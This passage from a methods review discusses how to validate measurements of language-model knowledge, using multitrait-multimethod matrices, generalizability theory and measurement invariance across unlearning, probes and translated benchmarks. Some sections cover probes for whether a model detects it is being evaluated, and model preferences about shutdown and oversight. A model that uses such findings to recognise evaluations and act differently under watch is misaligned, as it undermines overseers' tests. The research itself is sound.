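| Succeeds | Succeeds | The model knows the fact and can state it, or both methods learned the answer or a cue to it from labelled examples. | User's gender: 97.7% from outputs, 87.0% from internal states |
| Succeeds | Fails | The probe used the wrong layer or token, the information isn't linear, the model computes it only after the new prompt, or the prompt supplied the answer. | Encoded instruction: 96.8 from outputs, 21.4 with the logit lens |
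| Fails | Succeeds | The model no longer uses the information, training suppresses the answer, the search missed a prompt that works, or the probe reads something other than the fact. | Athletes after output-tracing edits: soft prompts mostly near chance, probes almost 100% |
| Fails | Fails | The model lacks the fact, it computes the fact only after other inputs, or both methods are too weak. | Secret word on direct demand: at most 7.2% from outputs and 4.1% from internal states |

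The last row matters most for claims that knowledge is gone. The secret-word models show that both kinds of method can fail even when a model still has the knowledge and regularly uses it. Retraining is most useful here because it doesn't depend on finding the right prompt or layer, but it requires putting a model that never learned the facts through the same retraining as a control.

When only the prompt succeeds, the best check is again to try the prompt on facts that the model can't know. When only the probe succeeds, comparing different edits of the same facts can help, as it did with the athletes' names.

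Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, show that a result can move from one row to another when the prompt changes. They compared written answers, answer logits and linear probes on the same questions, using a fixed set of prompts rather than optimized ones. For one unlearning method, the probes found no meaningful information under any condition tested. For another, changing the prompt made both the answers and the probes more accurate, so the probe's earlier failure had depended on the input, as with the secret word.

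No published study seems to have applied direct queries, optimized prompts and probes to the same facts and reported whether they agreed on each one. Guo and colleagues come closest, but they report only averages. If a soft prompt recovers 40% of a set of facts and a probe recovers 60%, the probe may recover every fact that the prompt does, or the two may recover entirely different facts. In the first case the probe is the more sensitive method, while in the second each method detects knowledge that the other misses. To distinguish these cases, a study would need to test facts the model has learned, facts it has unlearned and facts it has never seen, and record every method's result for each fact.

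## Measuring how much of a score comes from the method

A study that recorded every method's score for every fact could do more than count agreements. It could estimate how much of each score reflects the model's knowledge and how much reflects the method. Psychologists have had a procedure for this since 1959, and it needs only a table of correlations. (A correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.)

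In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued that every test score reflects both the trait the tester wants to measure and the procedure used to measure it. Two tests may therefore agree because they measure the same trait or because they use the same procedure. One of their examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with the child's courtesy score on a word-association test. Perhaps the classmates gave children they liked high ratings on everything. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

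Campbell and Fiske therefore asked researchers to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and to compare all the correlations in a *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. Researchers can use the matrix to test for *convergent validity*, which means that different methods agree on the same trait, and *discriminant validity*, which means that measures of different traits stay distinct. The matrix also reveals method variance.

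### A matrix for one model

In psychology, the cases in such a matrix are the people who take the tests. For a single language model, they can be the entities it is tested on. Suppose a researcher picks 500 people with published biographies. The two traits are the model's knowledge of each person's birthplace and its knowledge of their occupation. The three methods are a direct query, a linear probe and an optimized prompt. Measuring both traits with each method gives six scores per person, and the matrix contains the correlations among these scores across all 500 people. The researcher has to train the probe and optimize the prompts on data about people outside this group.

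Each score should measure how clearly the method favours the right answer over wrong ones, as $K$ or a margin does. Right-or-wrong marks can mislead because a difference in success rates alone lowers their correlation. If a probe recovers 60% of the birthplaces, including all of the 40% that a prompt recovers, their marks correlate at only 0.67.

The numbers in the following example are invented. Assume that each score is a weighted sum of three independent parts:

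$$\text{score} = 0.7 \times \text{knowledge} + \lambda \times \text{method effect} + \text{random error}$$

Psychometricians call the weights *loadings*. Scores, knowledge and method effects all have a variance of 1. The method effect is anything other than knowledge that shifts a person's scores on both relations under that method. For example, a probe may give higher scores to people with short names, which Klein's edits could reveal in a single probe. The loading $\lambda$ is 0.3 for the direct query, 0.5 for the probe and 0.6 for the optimized prompt. Knowledge of birthplaces and knowledge of occupations correlate at 0.4, because a model trained on a lot of text about someone tends to have learned both.

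These assumptions determine all the correlations:

- Same relation, different methods: $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.
- Different relations, different methods: $0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.196$.
- Different relations, same method: $0.196 + \lambda^2$, which is 0.286 for the query, 0.446 for the probe and 0.556 for the optimized prompt.

In the full matrix below, the numbers in parentheses are *reliabilities*, the correlations each score would have with a repeat of the same measurement. They equal $0.49 + \lambda^2$.

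| | Query, birthplace | Query, occupation | Probe, birthplace | Probe, occupation | Prompt, birthplace | Prompt, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, birthplace | (0.58) | | | | | |
| Query, occupation | 0.286 | (0.58) | | | | |
| Probe, birthplace | **0.49** | 0.196 | (0.74) | | | |
| Probe, occupation | 0.196 | **0.49** | 0.446 | (0.74) | | |
| Prompt, birthplace | **0.49** | 0.196 | **0.49** | 0.196 | (0.85) | |
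| Prompt, occupation | 0.196 | **0.49** | 0.196 | **0.49** | 0.556 | (0.85) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

- Correlations between different methods for the same trait (in bold) should be well above zero. Here they are all 0.49.
- They should exceed the correlations that share neither trait nor method. They do, by 0.49 to 0.196.
- They should exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. The query and the probe pass, but the optimized prompt fails, because 0.49 is less than 0.556.
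- The traits should show the same pattern of correlations whichever methods measure them. Checking this takes at least three traits, so the researcher would have to add a relation such as native language.

The optimized prompt's score for a person's birthplace therefore predicts its own score for that person's occupation better than it predicts the other methods' scores for the birthplace. Yet the optimized prompt has the highest reliability of the three methods, so a researcher who only repeated each measurement would pick it as the best.

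The prompt is still useful even though it fails the third criterion. Campbell and Fiske thought that most tests of individual differences failed it, and the prompt's agreement with the other methods about birthplaces is far higher than the 0.196 that the link between the two relations would produce. The failure is a reason to look for the method effect and remove it.

### Random error and low agreement

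Random error lowers every correlation, but it lowers those involving an unreliable score the most. The standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. For the optimized prompt, the correlation between relations becomes 0.556/0.85, or 0.65. The prompt's agreement with the direct query becomes 0.70, and its agreement with the probe becomes 0.62. After the correction, the prompt passes the comparison with the query and fails only the one with the probe, so part of its apparent failure came from the query's low reliability.

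A gap of 0.07 could also be partly due to sampling error, since with 500 people each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03. Larger samples are easier to get with language models, because testing 5,000 people takes little more effort than testing 500.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, say that random error and the lack of formal tests are among the main weaknesses of the original procedure. They recommend measuring each combination of trait and method with several indicators, estimating the correlations without the random error, and testing each criterion statistically. For a language model, the indicators could be several wordings of each query and several probes trained on different samples. One can also fit a model with a factor for every trait and every method, similar to the equation above. Marsh and colleagues warn that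 such models often fail to converge or produce impossible negative variances, even on data simulated to fit them.

Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations when two methods, such as the probe and the prompt, hardly correlate. Both methods may be poor, one of them may measure something else, or the trait may not be a single thing. The third is a serious possibility for knowledge, because a fact can be decodable from internal states even if no prompt elicits it. The low correlation would then reflect two real properties of the model. What counts as a method effect also depends on the researcher's aim. A model's tendency to refuse questions about obscure people distorts a measurement of knowledge, but someone studying refusals would treat that tendency as the trait.

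Correlations are also unaffected by any error that is the same for everyone. If a method scored every person 0.2 too low, the matrix would not change, so comparing levels between groups or models requires other tools.

### When two methods share their errors

The example assumed that the methods' effects were independent. Suppose instead that the researcher uses the same labelled facts to train the probe and to search for the prompt, and both pick up the same accidental patterns. If their method effects correlate at 0.5, every correlation between the two methods rises by $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Their correlation on the same relation rises from 0.49 to 0.64. The direct query's correlation with each of them is still 0.49, so it now looks like the outlier.

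This error is visible in the matrix because the correlation between the probe's birthplace score and the prompt's occupation score also rises, from 0.196 to 0.346. The gap between same-relation and different-relation correlations stays at 0.294. Campbell and Fiske recommend judging methods by that gap when the methods may not be independent.

A cue that helps with only one relation is much harder to detect. The probe and the prompt might both learn from the same labels which surnames suggest which countries, which would improve guesses about birthplaces but not occupations. If the probe's birthplace scores load on this cue at 0.5 and the prompt's at 0.3, their agreement about birthplaces again rises to 0.64, but the correlations between different relations stay at 0.196. The matrix would look almost the same if the probe and the prompt instead measured knowledge of birthplaces better than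 the query did. No correlation would differ by more than about 0.03, roughly the standard error for 500 people.

Preventing shared errors is therefore better than looking for them afterwards. The probe and the prompt should be trained on different people, ideally with labels from different databases. Running both on a model with random weights also helps, because any correlation between their scores there must come from something other than knowledge.

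Shared error can also affect methods that don't train on labels. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, had five language-model judges read transcripts of depression interviews and decide whether there was enough evidence to assess each symptom. With symptoms as traits and judges as methods, the correlations averaged 0.738 for the same symptom and 0.309 for different symptoms, which looks like good validity. But the five judges provided only about as much independent information as 1.4 judges would. This figure is the *participation ratio* of the eigenvalues $e_i$ of the judges' correlation matrix:

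$$\frac{\left(\sum e_i\right)^2}{\sum e_i^2}$$

If every pair of the five judges had a correlation of 0.8, the correlation matrix would have one eigenvalue of 4.2 and four of 0.2, and the ratio would be 25/17.8, or about 1.4.

A low ratio alone isn't evidence of error, since five perfect judges would always agree and have a ratio of 1. A test with known answers is more informative. Xu, Zhu and colleagues altered the evidence in transcripts, for example by making a statement about sleeplessness refer to someone else. Human annotators then gave the intended answer in 80% to 92% of cases, while the three models in a newer panel did so in only 4% to 28%. The panel's combined verdicts did match those of human annotators on 76.5% of ordinary cases. Its results had also looked acceptable in a matrix (0.514 for the same symptom and 0.235 for different ones), so the models' agreement with one another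 did not reveal how badly they handled changed evidence.

### Other matrices for language models

Most published uses of the matrix on language models concern personality or attitudes, and the methods compared are often too similar to show much about how the method affects scores. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared scores from two personality questionnaires. It accepted discriminant validity for a trait if the correlation between the two questionnaires on that trait was, on average, more than 0.40 higher than their correlations across different traits. But a tendency to agree with statements could affect scores on both questionnaires. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, so agreement between two questionnaires is closer to reliability.

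Studies that compare models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour have found mismatches. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) combined a questionnaire matrix with ratings of 2,500 responses to behavioural prompts, and found that the models' descriptions of themselves differed from how they behaved. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), tests of sexism, racism and moral views correlated with one another as theory predicts, but their correlations with the models' behaviour in related tasks were weak or negative. The models that behaved in the most sexist or racist ways tended to get the lowest scores on the sexism and racism tests.

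The same problem could affect measurements of knowledge. Free text, forced choice and P(True) are all direct queries, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between one of them and a probe.

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the matrix to nine measures of model behaviour, such as how much answers change under paraphrasing. It sorts the measures by trait and method, but no method in its table measures more than one of the three main traits. The matrix therefore lacks correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which revealed the optimized prompt's problem in the example.

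### How many wordings a score needs

The matrix compares a few distinct methods. Often a researcher instead has one method that could use many different wordings, and wants to know how much the choice of wording affects the scores. *Generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variance of scores among everything that varied in a study. The *object of measurement* is what the researcher wants to compare, such as models or facts. The *facets* are conditions that could just as well have been different, such as the wording or the test items.

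Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, used this theory to examine probes for *evaluation awareness*, meaning a model's internal representation that it is being tested. To build these probes, researchers average a model's internal states over prompts that announce an evaluation, and separately over prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference between the two averages is a direction in the space of internal states. The model's score is how far the direction's AUC on labelled test items is from 0.5, at the layer where that distance is largest. Researchers had previously compared these scores across models to study whether larger models are more aware of evaluations.

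Noël wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use, paired them in all 36 ways around identical task text, and ran them through four Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One evaluation description told the model that human supervisors were watching. Scores rose with model size when this description was paired with one of an agent halfway through a job (a correlation of 0.94 with the logarithm of size), but fell when it was paired with one of a private everyday chat (−0.82). Over all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 negative. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range of these correlations.

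The trend was a stable consequence of the wording, although a correlation over four models can easily be a fluke. When Noël split the test items in half and calculated each wording's trend separately in each half, the trends from the two halves correlated at 0.87 after a correction for the smaller samples.

Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. The *generalizability coefficient* is the share of variance in observed scores that reflects real differences between the objects of measurement, when the study uses $k$ wordings and $n$ blocks of items:

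$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mw}^2}{k} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n} + \dfrac{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}{kn}}$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the variance between models. The term $\sigma_{mw}^2$ measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ measures how much they change with the items, and $\sigma_{\text{res}}^2$ is the residual variance. The coefficient for the usual design, with one wording and one sample of items, was 0.018, while the conventional target is 0.80.

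Noël's figures imply that, if $\sigma_m^2$ is 1, $\sigma_{mw}^2$ is about 47 and $\sigma_{mi}^2$ is about 3.5. With one wording, even unlimited items would raise the coefficient only to 1/(1 + 47), or 0.021. Unlimited wordings with Noël's four blocks of items would raise it to about 1/(1 + 3.5/4), or 0.53 (0.541 from the unrounded components). That is still below 0.80, so adding items would become worthwhile once there were enough wordings. Noël estimates that about nine wordings would be enough if the models differed as much as published scores suggest.

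The 36 wordings also provide less information than 36 independent ones would, because they combine just six descriptions of each kind. Ignoring this would have raised the coefficient for the whole study from 0.257 to 0.629. Combining six openings with six answer formats to make 36 queries would create the same problem.

Analysis choices that most papers don't report had an even larger effect than wording. Noël tried 12 versions of the analysis that were all consistent with a published description of the method but differed in details such as which layers to search and how to treat blank tokens and line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source.

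Noël repeated the experiment on two other model families. The table includes Qwen 2.5 again, and its coefficient drops from 0.018 to 0.012 when recalculated in the same way as the others.

| Models | Number | Variance between models | Coefficient | $\sigma_{mw}^2 / \sigma_{mi}^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 0.012 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.067 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3, thinking template | 6 | 2.3% | 0.053 | 9.1 |
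| OLMo 2 | 4 | 13.1% | 0.263 | 2.1 |

In every row, the wording adds more noise to comparisons between models than the items do, and the coefficient is far below 0.80. The exact values are much less informative, because the variance between four models is estimated from only three independent differences, and the coefficient for OLMo 2 is about 20 times the one for Qwen 2.5.

Noël studied evaluation awareness, so the percentages may not carry over to factual knowledge. A classifier given only the words of the test items could separate the two classes with an AUC of 0.993, so the scores may have had little to do with awareness. But researchers also build truthfulness probes by subtracting averages in this way, and they could run the same experiment on facts with several wordings.

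### Wordings, formats and repeats

Changing the question format can matter as much as changing the wording. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and human oversight, in five formats with five repeats each. Three models gave too many unusable answers, so the analysis covers the other five. The part of a model's preference profile that stayed the same across formats had a variance of 0.028, compared with 0.196 for the part that changed with the format. The format thus accounted for 0.196/(0.196 + 0.028), or about 88%, of the difference between models' preferences.

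The baseline for that figure is well above zero. When Hung simulated data in which the format had no effect, the same calculation gave 28% on average because the estimates are noisy. Studies of knowledge could take the same easy precaution of simulating a study in which the method makes no difference.

With five formats and five repeats, the coefficient was 0.348. Doubling the repeats would raise it to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. But the new formats have to be substantially different. Asking for a choice between two outcomes and asking the model to predict its own choice gave results that correlated at 0.99. The choice format correlated at only 0.01 and −0.29 with two formats that measure the threshold at which a model gives up points. The coefficient also varied widely between outcomes, which the overall figure doesn't show. It was 0.894 for attitudes to human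 oversight and zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights. For the same reason, a study of facts should report each relation separately.

Prompts don't always have such large effects. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in how original models' ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many ideas models produced. The choice of model explained 41% and 51%, respectively. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also found that three prompting strategies contributed little variance. A prompt that raises every model's score by the same amount doesn't affect their ranking. It matters only when someone compares scores with a fixed cutoff, for which generalizability theory has a stricter, absolute coefficient. In Noël's main study, that coefficient was 0.014.

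A researcher studying factual knowledge in one model can treat people as the object of measurement and ask how well the scores separate those whose birthplaces the model knows from the rest. In the invented matrix, the average of the three birthplace scores has a coefficient of 0.74 if we treat the methods as a sample from a larger set. If the probe and the prompt share the surname cue, the calculated coefficient rises to 0.78 because the formula counts all agreement between methods as knowledge, but the share of the variance that comes from knowledge falls to 0.71. The same effect may explain why the first panel of judges in *EVIDIAL* had a coefficient of 0.949 despite providing so little independent information.

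Treating methods as a random sample is questionable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the theory requires prompt variants to measure the same thing. They should therefore have the same content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. Paraphrases of a direct query can meet this condition, and averaging over them reduces the error from wording. A query, a probe and an optimized prompt don't meet it, so comparing them in a matrix is safer than averaging them.

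### Too few models, and too closely related

These statistics come from research on people, where a psychologist can sample hundreds from a population of millions. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) objects that the population of language models is hard even to define, let alone sample. The usual methods also assume that the same traits underlie all test-takers' scores in the same way, which may not hold for models with different designs and training. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adds that models' sensitivity to prompts makes it harder to assume their traits are stable.

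Estimates from only a few models can be almost uninformative. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores from five models, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide that the scores might not distinguish the models at all, or might meet the conventional standard for reliability.

Adding models can raise a coefficient without improving the measurement. Noël first calculated a coefficient for comparing model families with a single wording and got 0.00002. Adding SmolLM2, a family of very small models, raised it to 0.640 because the new family was smaller than the others, which made the families easier to tell apart. Noël therefore declined to treat the higher figure as evidence of reliability.

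For ordinary benchmarks, results exist for far more models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. But many models share training data or descend from the same original, so they are not 156 independent cases. The factor may also mostly reflect model size. On another collection of benchmarks, Kearns removed such a factor by including size in the statistical model. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes two factor analyses, a few months apart, that reached different conclusions, most likely because they covered different models.

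A matrix for one model avoids much of this difficulty, because its cases are people, cities or companies, which exist in large numbers. The researcher still has to say which population the cases represent. If all 500 people are world-famous, the model may know nearly everything about them. The scores will then hardly vary, and the correlations will be low even if every method works well. People from the same family or sports team also aren't fully independent cases. The conclusions apply only to the model tested, so an auditor who wants to use the same probe or prompt on another model has to check it again there.

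## Checking that scores mean the same across models and prompts

An evaluator who finds that a model's score on hazardous facts fell after unlearning wants to conclude that the model knows less. That follows only if the same knowledge would have earned the same score before and after. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, stated this condition precisely, crediting the definition to earlier work by Mellenbergh. A score $X$ is *measurement invariant* if

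$$F(x\mid w,v)=F(x\mid w)$$

for all values of $x$, $w$ and $v$. Here $F$ is the distribution of the score, $w$ is the amount of the underlying trait and $v$ is the group. Among cases with the same amount of knowledge, the group makes no further difference to the scores. For people, the groups might be sexes or age bands. For language models, they can be models, versions of a model, prompts or languages, and the cases can be individual facts.

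A measure can be invariant even when the groups have different scores. For example, a large model may score higher than a small one because it knows more.

### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually test invariance with a linear model, which Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, describe in detail:

$$x=\nu+\lambda\eta+\varepsilon$$

Let $x$ be the logit margin for YES over NO when a model judges a statement in one particular wording. The trait $\eta$ is the model's evidence that the statement is true, positive if its knowledge favours the statement and negative if its knowledge counts against it. The intercept $\nu$ is the average margin when the model has no evidence either way. The loading $\lambda$ is how much the margin changes per unit of evidence, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else that affects the margin.

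Researchers can't separate these parts using a single wording, so they fit the model to several wordings at once and check how much of it is the same in every group. Each level in the table adds a requirement to the one above it.

| Level | What must be equal | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which scores reflect which trait | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait goes with something else, such as a person's fame |
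| Scalar | Intercepts | Average levels of the trait |
| Strict | Variance of $\varepsilon$ | Single scores, and pass rates at a fixed cutoff |

Psychometricians disagree about which level of invariance in the table a comparison requires. Leitgöb and colleagues consider scalar invariance enough for comparing averages. Wu, Li and Zumbo treat strict invariance as necessary for any comparison of constructs. Meredith argued that fair selection requires strict invariance, because equally qualified applicants have different chances of passing a cutoff if the test is noisier for one group.

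To test a level, researchers add its constraints and see how much worse the model fits. A common rule is that the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit, shouldn't drop by more than about 0.01. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) applied this rule to a survey scale on support for military AI in nine countries. When the researchers treated support as a single attitude, the CFI fell by 0.002 at the metric level and 0.015 at the scalar level, so average support wasn't comparable between countries. When they split support into two attitudes, the same answers narrowly passed at the scalar level, with a drop of 0.009.

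### A shift that leaves the ranking alone

Suppose a model's margins are centred at +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, each with a standard deviation of 1. If half of the statements are true, a threshold at zero gives 84% accuracy, and the AUC is 0.92.

If a new prompt raises every margin by 3, true statements are centred at 4 and false ones at 2, so the model answers YES to nearly everything and its accuracy falls to 51%. The order of the statements doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92. The ranking, unlike the accuracy, can therefore be compared across the two prompts. Only the intercept has moved, so moving the threshold to 3 restores the accuracy to 84%. Qwen3-0.6B had such an offset on Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where all its margins were positive.

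A lower AUC doesn't necessarily mean the model knows less, because AUC can fall while the model's evidence stays the same. With the same evidence, halving the loading moves the centres to +0.5 and −0.5 and lowers the AUC to 0.76. Doubling the noise without changing the loading or the evidence also lowers it to 0.76.

The standard test can miss the shift in this example. If five wordings all gain 3 points, a model with equal intercepts still fits perfectly, because a higher average $\eta$ accounts for the whole change. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a critique of a checklist for analysing questionnaires, makes the general point that the test doesn't detect an outside influence that affects all items equally, so passing the test isn't sufficient for validity.

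An evaluator can use statements labelled true or false to check whether a change in margins reflects knowledge. More knowledge should raise the margins of true statements and lower those of false ones, so if both rise, the cause is not knowledge. An evaluator should therefore include equal numbers of true and false statements and examine the average margin of each group before trusting a fit index.

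### Comparing models, versions and transferred tools

Most invariance studies relevant to language models cover questionnaires or translated benchmarks. For other comparisons, we have to infer the likely problem from how the methods work.

The first thing to check between a small and a large model is whether their intercepts differ. Invented statements can help estimate each intercept. Neither model can have learned whether "Orvane is the capital of Telluria" is true, so the average margin over many such statements shows which answer each model favors without evidence. The estimate may be off for real countries, because a model may say NO more readily to names it has never seen. A useful check is to compare the estimate with the midpoint between the model's average margins for true and false statements about real countries.

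Unlearning could change any part of the equation. A habit of answering NO to questions about viruses would lower the intercept for those questions, so the margins of true and false statements would fall together. Facts on unrelated topics can serve as a reference, since the training should not have changed them. It is harder to tell whether unlearning removed the evidence or only disconnected it from the answer, as some of Guo and colleagues' edits to athletes' sports apparently did. If the loading is zero, the margins don't depend on what the model knows, so they look the same as those of a model that knows nothing. Telling these cases apart requires another method, such as a probe or retraining on other facts.

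A probe trained on one model and used on its fine-tuned version has fixed weights $w$, but the states it reads have changed. If the average state over the same balanced statements moves from $\bar h$ to $\bar h'$, the average score moves by

$$w\cdot(\bar h'-\bar h)$$

This is a change of intercept if the model's knowledge of those statements hasn't changed. The loading falls if the fine-tuned model represents truth along a somewhat different direction. To check which has changed, the researcher trains a second probe on the fine-tuned model with the same labelled facts. If the old probe matches the new one's AUC and only needs a new threshold, the intercept is the main problem. If the old probe's AUC is clearly lower, its low scores are poor evidence that fine-tuning removed any knowledge.

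Soft prompts are the hardest tool to transfer. One made for BERT doesn't fit Gemma-3-4B-it because Gemma's vectors are longer. Separately trained models with vectors of equal length may still use them differently, and then even configural invariance fails. A simple test is to try the transferred prompt on facts that both models get right when asked directly. If the second model now gets these wrong, its score on other facts can't be interpreted. The alternative is to use the same search procedure to optimize a new prompt for each model, with separate controls for leaked answers.

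### Questions that change difficulty in translation

Sometimes a few questions, rather than the whole test, make scores hard to compare. A question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) when test-takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having equal knowledge. For example, Arabic uses the same word for Tunisia and its capital, Tunis. A model asked for the capital in Arabic can get it right by repeating the country's name, which would be wrong in English.

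A standard test fits a logistic regression to each question:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_0+\beta_1\theta+\beta_2 g$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a correct answer, $\theta$ is the test-taker's overall ability and $g$ is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. If $\beta_2$ is clearly different from zero, the question favours one group at equal ability. The groups mustn't be defined by ability. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) split students into a stronger and a weaker half and got a $\beta_2$ of 76.61 for one exam question. That value would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about $10^{33}$, which suggests the regression failed.

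Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested translated benchmarks for DIF, with language models as the test-takers. They gave 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages to 102 models, and 400 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, in seven languages to 103 models. For each language, they estimated every question's difficulty $b$ from

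$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

Question difficulties in two languages can be compared only on a common scale. Dhar and colleagues set this scale using *anchor items*, the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages.

On average, 48.3% of the remaining mathematics problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions changed significantly in difficulty relative to English. Swahili had the highest share of such questions on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest in mathematics, at 63%. Across all tested questions, the average shift was 1.14 for mathematics and 1.50 for MMLU. A shift of 1.14 towards greater difficulty lowers a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 50% to 24%.

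These numbers depend on the anchors. If translation made every question equally harder, the anchors would shift too, and the change would show up as lower model ability in that language. Many of the models are probably also related, so some shifts that pass the significance tests may be due to chance. All of the models have fewer than 20 billion parameters, and translation may affect larger ones less. Still, the shifts are large on average, and they differ from question to question, so a single correction for each language wouldn't remove them.

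### Human tests on language models

Studies of personality questionnaires have found failures of measurement invariance at every level from configural to scalar, and one of these failures closely resembles a preference for answering YES. These results don't carry over directly to factual knowledge, because personality questions have no right answers.

*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) uses a questionnaire with opposite items, such as claims to be extraverted and introverted. Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5, and the researchers reversed the scale for one side of each trait. *Agree bias* is the average score on ordinary items minus the average on reversed ones. It is near zero for consistent answers and 4 for a program that always agrees strongly. The average was close to zero among about a million people,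 0.6 for GPT-4, and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. GPT-4's value was higher than that of 89% of the people, which isn't a statistically significant difference, while the other two models were clearly outside the human range. The reversed items serve the same purpose as false statements in a test of knowledge.

The same study gave these models a second questionnaire while they played 100 different personas. In people, the 60 items group neatly into five traits. No model's answers grouped that way, so the test failed at the configural level.

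*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4's loadings with people's. GPT-4 took the second questionnaire 100 times without personas. The item about being inventive had a loading of 0.25 on open-mindedness, compared with 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. Squared, these loadings mean that the trait explained about 6% of the variance in the model's answers and 36% in people's. However, the model's answers varied only because of random sampling, and there is little reason to expect random variation in one model to follow the differences between people. For 18 of the 60 items, the model gave the same answer every time.

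Newer models do better at the lowest level. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave four models information about particular people and had the models answer as those people. On one questionnaire, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected groups of items regardless of how much it was told about the person. But no model reached metric invariance with the human answers, and more than half of the items had significantly different loadings. On a second questionnaire, every model reached partial metric invariance, meaning that only some loadings differed. This was a less demanding test, because people's own answers to that questionnaire didn't separate cleanly into five traits.

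Zhang and Ma also tried correcting each item's average, which nearly eliminated the differences in average trait scores but hardly improved the correlations between the models' answers and people's. As with the shifted margins, correcting the level didn't change the ranking, which in their case was already poor.

*In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) had a model simulate men and women and tested invariance between the two groups. The CFI fell from 0.954 at the configural level to 0.953 at the metric level and 0.932 at the scalar level. The last drop is about twice the usual limit, yet the study counted its invariance hypothesis as supported.

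Changing only the format can also make the scores unreliable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reversed the order of the answer options in tests of sexism, racism and moral views. Llama 3.1 8B kept the same answer on 28% of the racism items, and Qwen 2.5 7B on 19% of the sexism items. When the researchers rephrased the items instead, most of the 17 models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 people.

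### New tests or limited comparisons

Sühr and colleagues (2026) conclude that evaluators should stop giving models tests designed for humans and develop tests for AI instead. A test's scoring depends on the population it was calibrated on, and a trait that describes people may not exist in a model. They extend the argument to benchmarks such as MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Gaining ten points in law therefore raises the total as much as gaining 58 in chemistry. Fine-tuning on legal texts could raise a model's total without making it more generally capable, so the total doesn't mean the same thing for differently trained models.

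The argument is convincing for personality and general intelligence. It is weaker for factual knowledge, because we can meaningfully ask whether a model associates Canberra with Australia without any theory of human traits. Even a new test written for language models would have to give comparable scores across model sizes, versions and languages.

The main alternative is *partial invariance*. *Psychometric properties of the Dresden Body Image Questionnaire* explains that full scalar invariance is often unrealistic, so researchers let the parameters of the worst-fitting items differ between groups and keep the rest equal. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993) discusses full and partial invariance as ways to put mood ratings from Minnesota and China on a common scale. *Mental Health Disparities Mediating Increased Risky Sexual Behavior in Sexual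 Minorities*, a twin study, describes a practical check in which researchers fit the data once with all items constrained and once with the problem items freed, then see whether the conclusion changes.

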